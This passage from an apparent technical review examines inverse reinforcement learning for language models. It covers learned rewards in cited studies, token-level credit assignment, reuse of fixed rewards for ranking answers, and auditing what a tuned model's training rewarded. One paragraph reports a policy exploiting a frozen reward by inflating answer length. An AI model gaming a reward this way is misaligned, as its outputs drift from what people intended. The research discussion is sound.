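The experiments used T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model, on maths problems, summarisation and translation. The reported gains were small in task performance and larger in the variety of answers. Each update on T5-base took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for supervised fine-tuning. Training the model on text it had generated added variety but hardly improved performance. This may be because a language model can't take back a token it has written, whereas a robot can learn to recover from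 a mistake.

This also weakens the argument from cloning's quadratic loss, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites in favour of learning a reward. Foster and colleagues' better bound for deterministic experts is also relevant because supervised fine-tuning uses the logarithmic loss.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also compared each answer's total learned reward with its task score. For inverse reinforcement learning, the rank correlation was 0.64 on summaries (ROUGE-1), 0.43 on translation and 0.17 on maths. For supervised fine-tuning, it was close to zero. These correlations appear to pool answers to different prompts. Supervised fine-tuning leaves each prompt's reward offset undetermined, so its rewards could correlate poorly with task scores even if they ranked the answers to each prompt correctly.

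In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use the fine-tuned model itself as a source of rewards. They fine-tune a model on 100,000 examples, save a copy halfway through, and then train further on the same prompts with the reward

log π_full(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

Across four base models and three benchmarks, GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to those of the fine-tuned model 55 to 67 percent of the time, counting ties as half. With log π_full alone, the figure was 40 to 51 percent. A log-probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers an answer's total, and training favours short answers.

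Subtracting log π_half counteracts this bias but also changes the objective. The sum of log π_half over an answer differs between answers to the same prompt, so it is not a shaping term. The new reward favours whatever the second half of fine-tuning made more likely. The higher win rates therefore show that further training in this direction is useful, but they don't show that Li and colleagues recovered the demonstrators' reward.

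*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts adversarial IRL to step-by-step solutions. Its discriminator learns to accept expert solutions and any model solution that reaches the expert's final answer. It learns to reject model solutions with a different final answer and expert solutions into which the researchers have inserted errors. These training labels stop it from merely recognising the expert's style, but they also make the reward resemble a checker trained with an answer key.

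The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school maths (GSM8K), questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and clinical questions (MedReason). Each cell gives two results, first for supervised fine-tuning and then for IRL with one score at the end of each solution.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1, 85.8 | 48.1, 48.5 | 65.4, 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6, 80.6 | 47.2, 43.3 | 79.5, 77.6 |
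| Qwen3-4B | 76.6, 90.4 | 53.9, 55.6 | 67.4, 68.9 |

IRL did better in seven of nine cases, but the gains outside GSM8K are smaller than the margins of error, about two points on each figure. Scoring every token made training less stable, and Qwen2.5-7B trained this way answered only 38.4 percent of GSM8K questions correctly.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, base the reward on eight features of an answer, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The demonstrations came from AI models rather than humans, mainly GPT-5.1, which wrote answers for adults and for children. After supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model won 79.0 percent of comparisons with the original model, according to an AI judge. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8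 percent. Training on the reward without any fine-tuning beforehand gave 72.1 percent, so with this many demonstrations the reward worked better when added to supervised fine-tuning than when used in its place.

### Moving credit between tokens

Demonstrations determine a reward for each token less fully than a reward for each answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps, writing a formula and then a result. The true reward is 2 for the right result and 0 for everything else. The wrong formula always leads to one of two wrong results. The model plans ahead and chooses by the softmax rule.

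| Step | True reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 0 | −0.21 |
| Wrong formula | 0 | −1.65 |
| Right result after correct formula | 2 | −0.13 |
| Wrong result after correct formula | 0 | −2.13 |
| Either result after wrong formula | 0 | −0.69 |

In the last column, every complete answer's total is 2.34 lower than its true total, so both rewards explain the same behaviour. But the true reward depends only on the result, while the log-policy reward penalises the wrong formula as soon as it is written. The −1.65 is Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much choosing that formula lowers the model's prospects. The model's behaviour determines this quantity, but not whether its reward penalises the wrong formula itself or only the consequences.

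With text, shaping can divide an answer's total reward among its tokens in any way, provided that answers with the same beginning get the same rewards for that beginning. This is possible because each piece of text can arise from a given prompt in only one way. Adversarial IRL's assumption that rewards depend only on the state doesn't restrict the division, since the text already includes its latest token, and so any reward for writing a token is equivalent to a reward for the resulting text.

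An anchor would settle the matter. If stopping is worth 0 whatever the text so far, then V(s) = −log π(stop|s), and the other rewards follow:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − log π(stop|s) + log π(stop|s′).

But stopping mid-sentence is surely worse than stopping at the end of a sentence. A good model also almost never stops mid-sentence, so the formula would depend on estimates of tiny probabilities.

Token rewards can still help find mistakes. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2, and the altered digit received a low reward. Fanconi and colleagues tested this systematically by changing a number or an operator in correct solutions and looking for the sharpest drop in reward. With a score on every token, the drop was within one token of the error in 48 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model, which is 36 to 54 percentage points better than chance. The test is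 fairly similar to the discriminator's training, which also used solutions with inserted errors.

### Reusing a fixed reward

Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt avoids the offset problem. Wiliński and colleagues used their reward to pick one of 16 answers by another model, and the judge preferred that answer to a random one from the same 16 in 58 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. In Fanconi and colleagues' experiments, choosing among 16 answers by reward beat random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the model that had dropped to 38.4 percent. With one score per solution, the change ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 6.4.

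Fanconi and colleagues rank answers by average reward per token, which can make the offset affect the ranking again. If all the answers to a prompt have an offset of −10, a 50-token answer loses 0.2 per token, but a 100-token answer loses only 0.1. Their discriminator's training fixes the level of its scores, but averaging an arbitrary compatible reward in this way could change the ranking.

They also tested transfer directly, using rewards learned with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on each of the three datasets to choose among answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 combinations improved on random choice, by up to 13 points when the reward came from a different dataset. This is good evidence that a fixed reward can help rank another model's answers to new kinds of questions, at least when each question has a definite answer. Random choice is an easy baseline, though. Majority voting on the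 final answers was a stronger baseline when there were more candidates, and weighting the votes by reward worked best overall.

A reward must be more accurate for training than for ranking, because training pushes the model towards answers the reward overrates. When Wiliński and colleagues froze their reward after fitting it, the fine-tuned model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, and its win rate was only 58.1 percent. The discriminator had learned to rate longer answers as more expert-like, and by the end of training it usually rated the model's answers above the experts' own.

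Refitting the discriminator during training kept answers near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8 percent win rate. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) justifies such updates on the general ground that a policy's outputs can drift away from the data used to train a fixed reward. But a reward that has to change with the model isn't a finished objective that others can reuse. Wiliński and colleagues refitted the reward when they tried another model and again when they tried another dataset, so those tests show that the method carries over, but not that the reward does.

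After length was removed from the features, the frozen reward did nearly as well as the refitted one, with win rates of 83.7 and 84.6 percent respectively. A fixed reward can therefore work as a training objective if its features leave no easy shortcut, but this test used the original model and dataset.

### Auditing a trained model

An auditor may want to know what a finished model's training rewarded. Suppose she sees two answers to a prompt, one from the tuned model π and one from the original model π₀. The odds that y₁ came from the tuned model are π(y₁|x)π₀(y₂|x) to π(y₂|x)π₀(y₁|x). If the tuned model is optimal under the penalty described earlier, these odds equal

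exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β).

Because the offset Z(x) cancels, learning to tell the two models' answers apart recovers differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, in units of β. These differences reflect only what tuning added, since anything the original model already favoured is part of π₀.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of such an audit on two small Pythia models that they had trained to be less toxic. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84 and 89 percent accuracy. But the researchers had sorted the training text by toxicity beforehand, so the rewards would probably have separated the two categories even if they had tuned the models for something else.

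Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data, and eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but gave quite different scores. They see this as a strength, because each reward may reflect a different human preference. However, all eight are stages of one fitting procedure, so their differences are not evidence of differences between people.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. The method compares short continuations by the tuned and original models, treating each continuation as one action. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses to represent the text. The distribution narrowed over five rounds of added data. More data would be expected to narrow the distribution somewhat even if the form of the reward were wrong,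 so the narrowing doesn't show that the rewards that remain probable are correct.

Bou and colleagues then retrained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the reward inferred from the first round of data, the model produced evasive fragments of text. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. They regard this as strong evidence that they recovered the true objective. But retraining the same original model for the same task is imitation, and any compatible reward is enough for that.

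Their test on single texts is more informative because it compares answers to different prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rewards of toxic and non-toxic texts were 1.8 standard deviations apart. Comparisons across prompts are possible because the reward depends only on the answer, so it can't include a separate offset for each prompt. This restriction serves as a normalisation, and it assumes that a text is equally good after any prompt.

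Ignoring the prompt is reasonable for toxicity, since an insult is usually an insult whatever came before it. It is much less reasonable for helpfulness, because "yes" can be the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another. When Bou and colleagues audited models for helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the better answer in only about 73 percent of pairs, and increasing the model size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters hardly helped. Ignoring the prompt may be part of the reason, though helpfulness is also harder to judge than toxicity.
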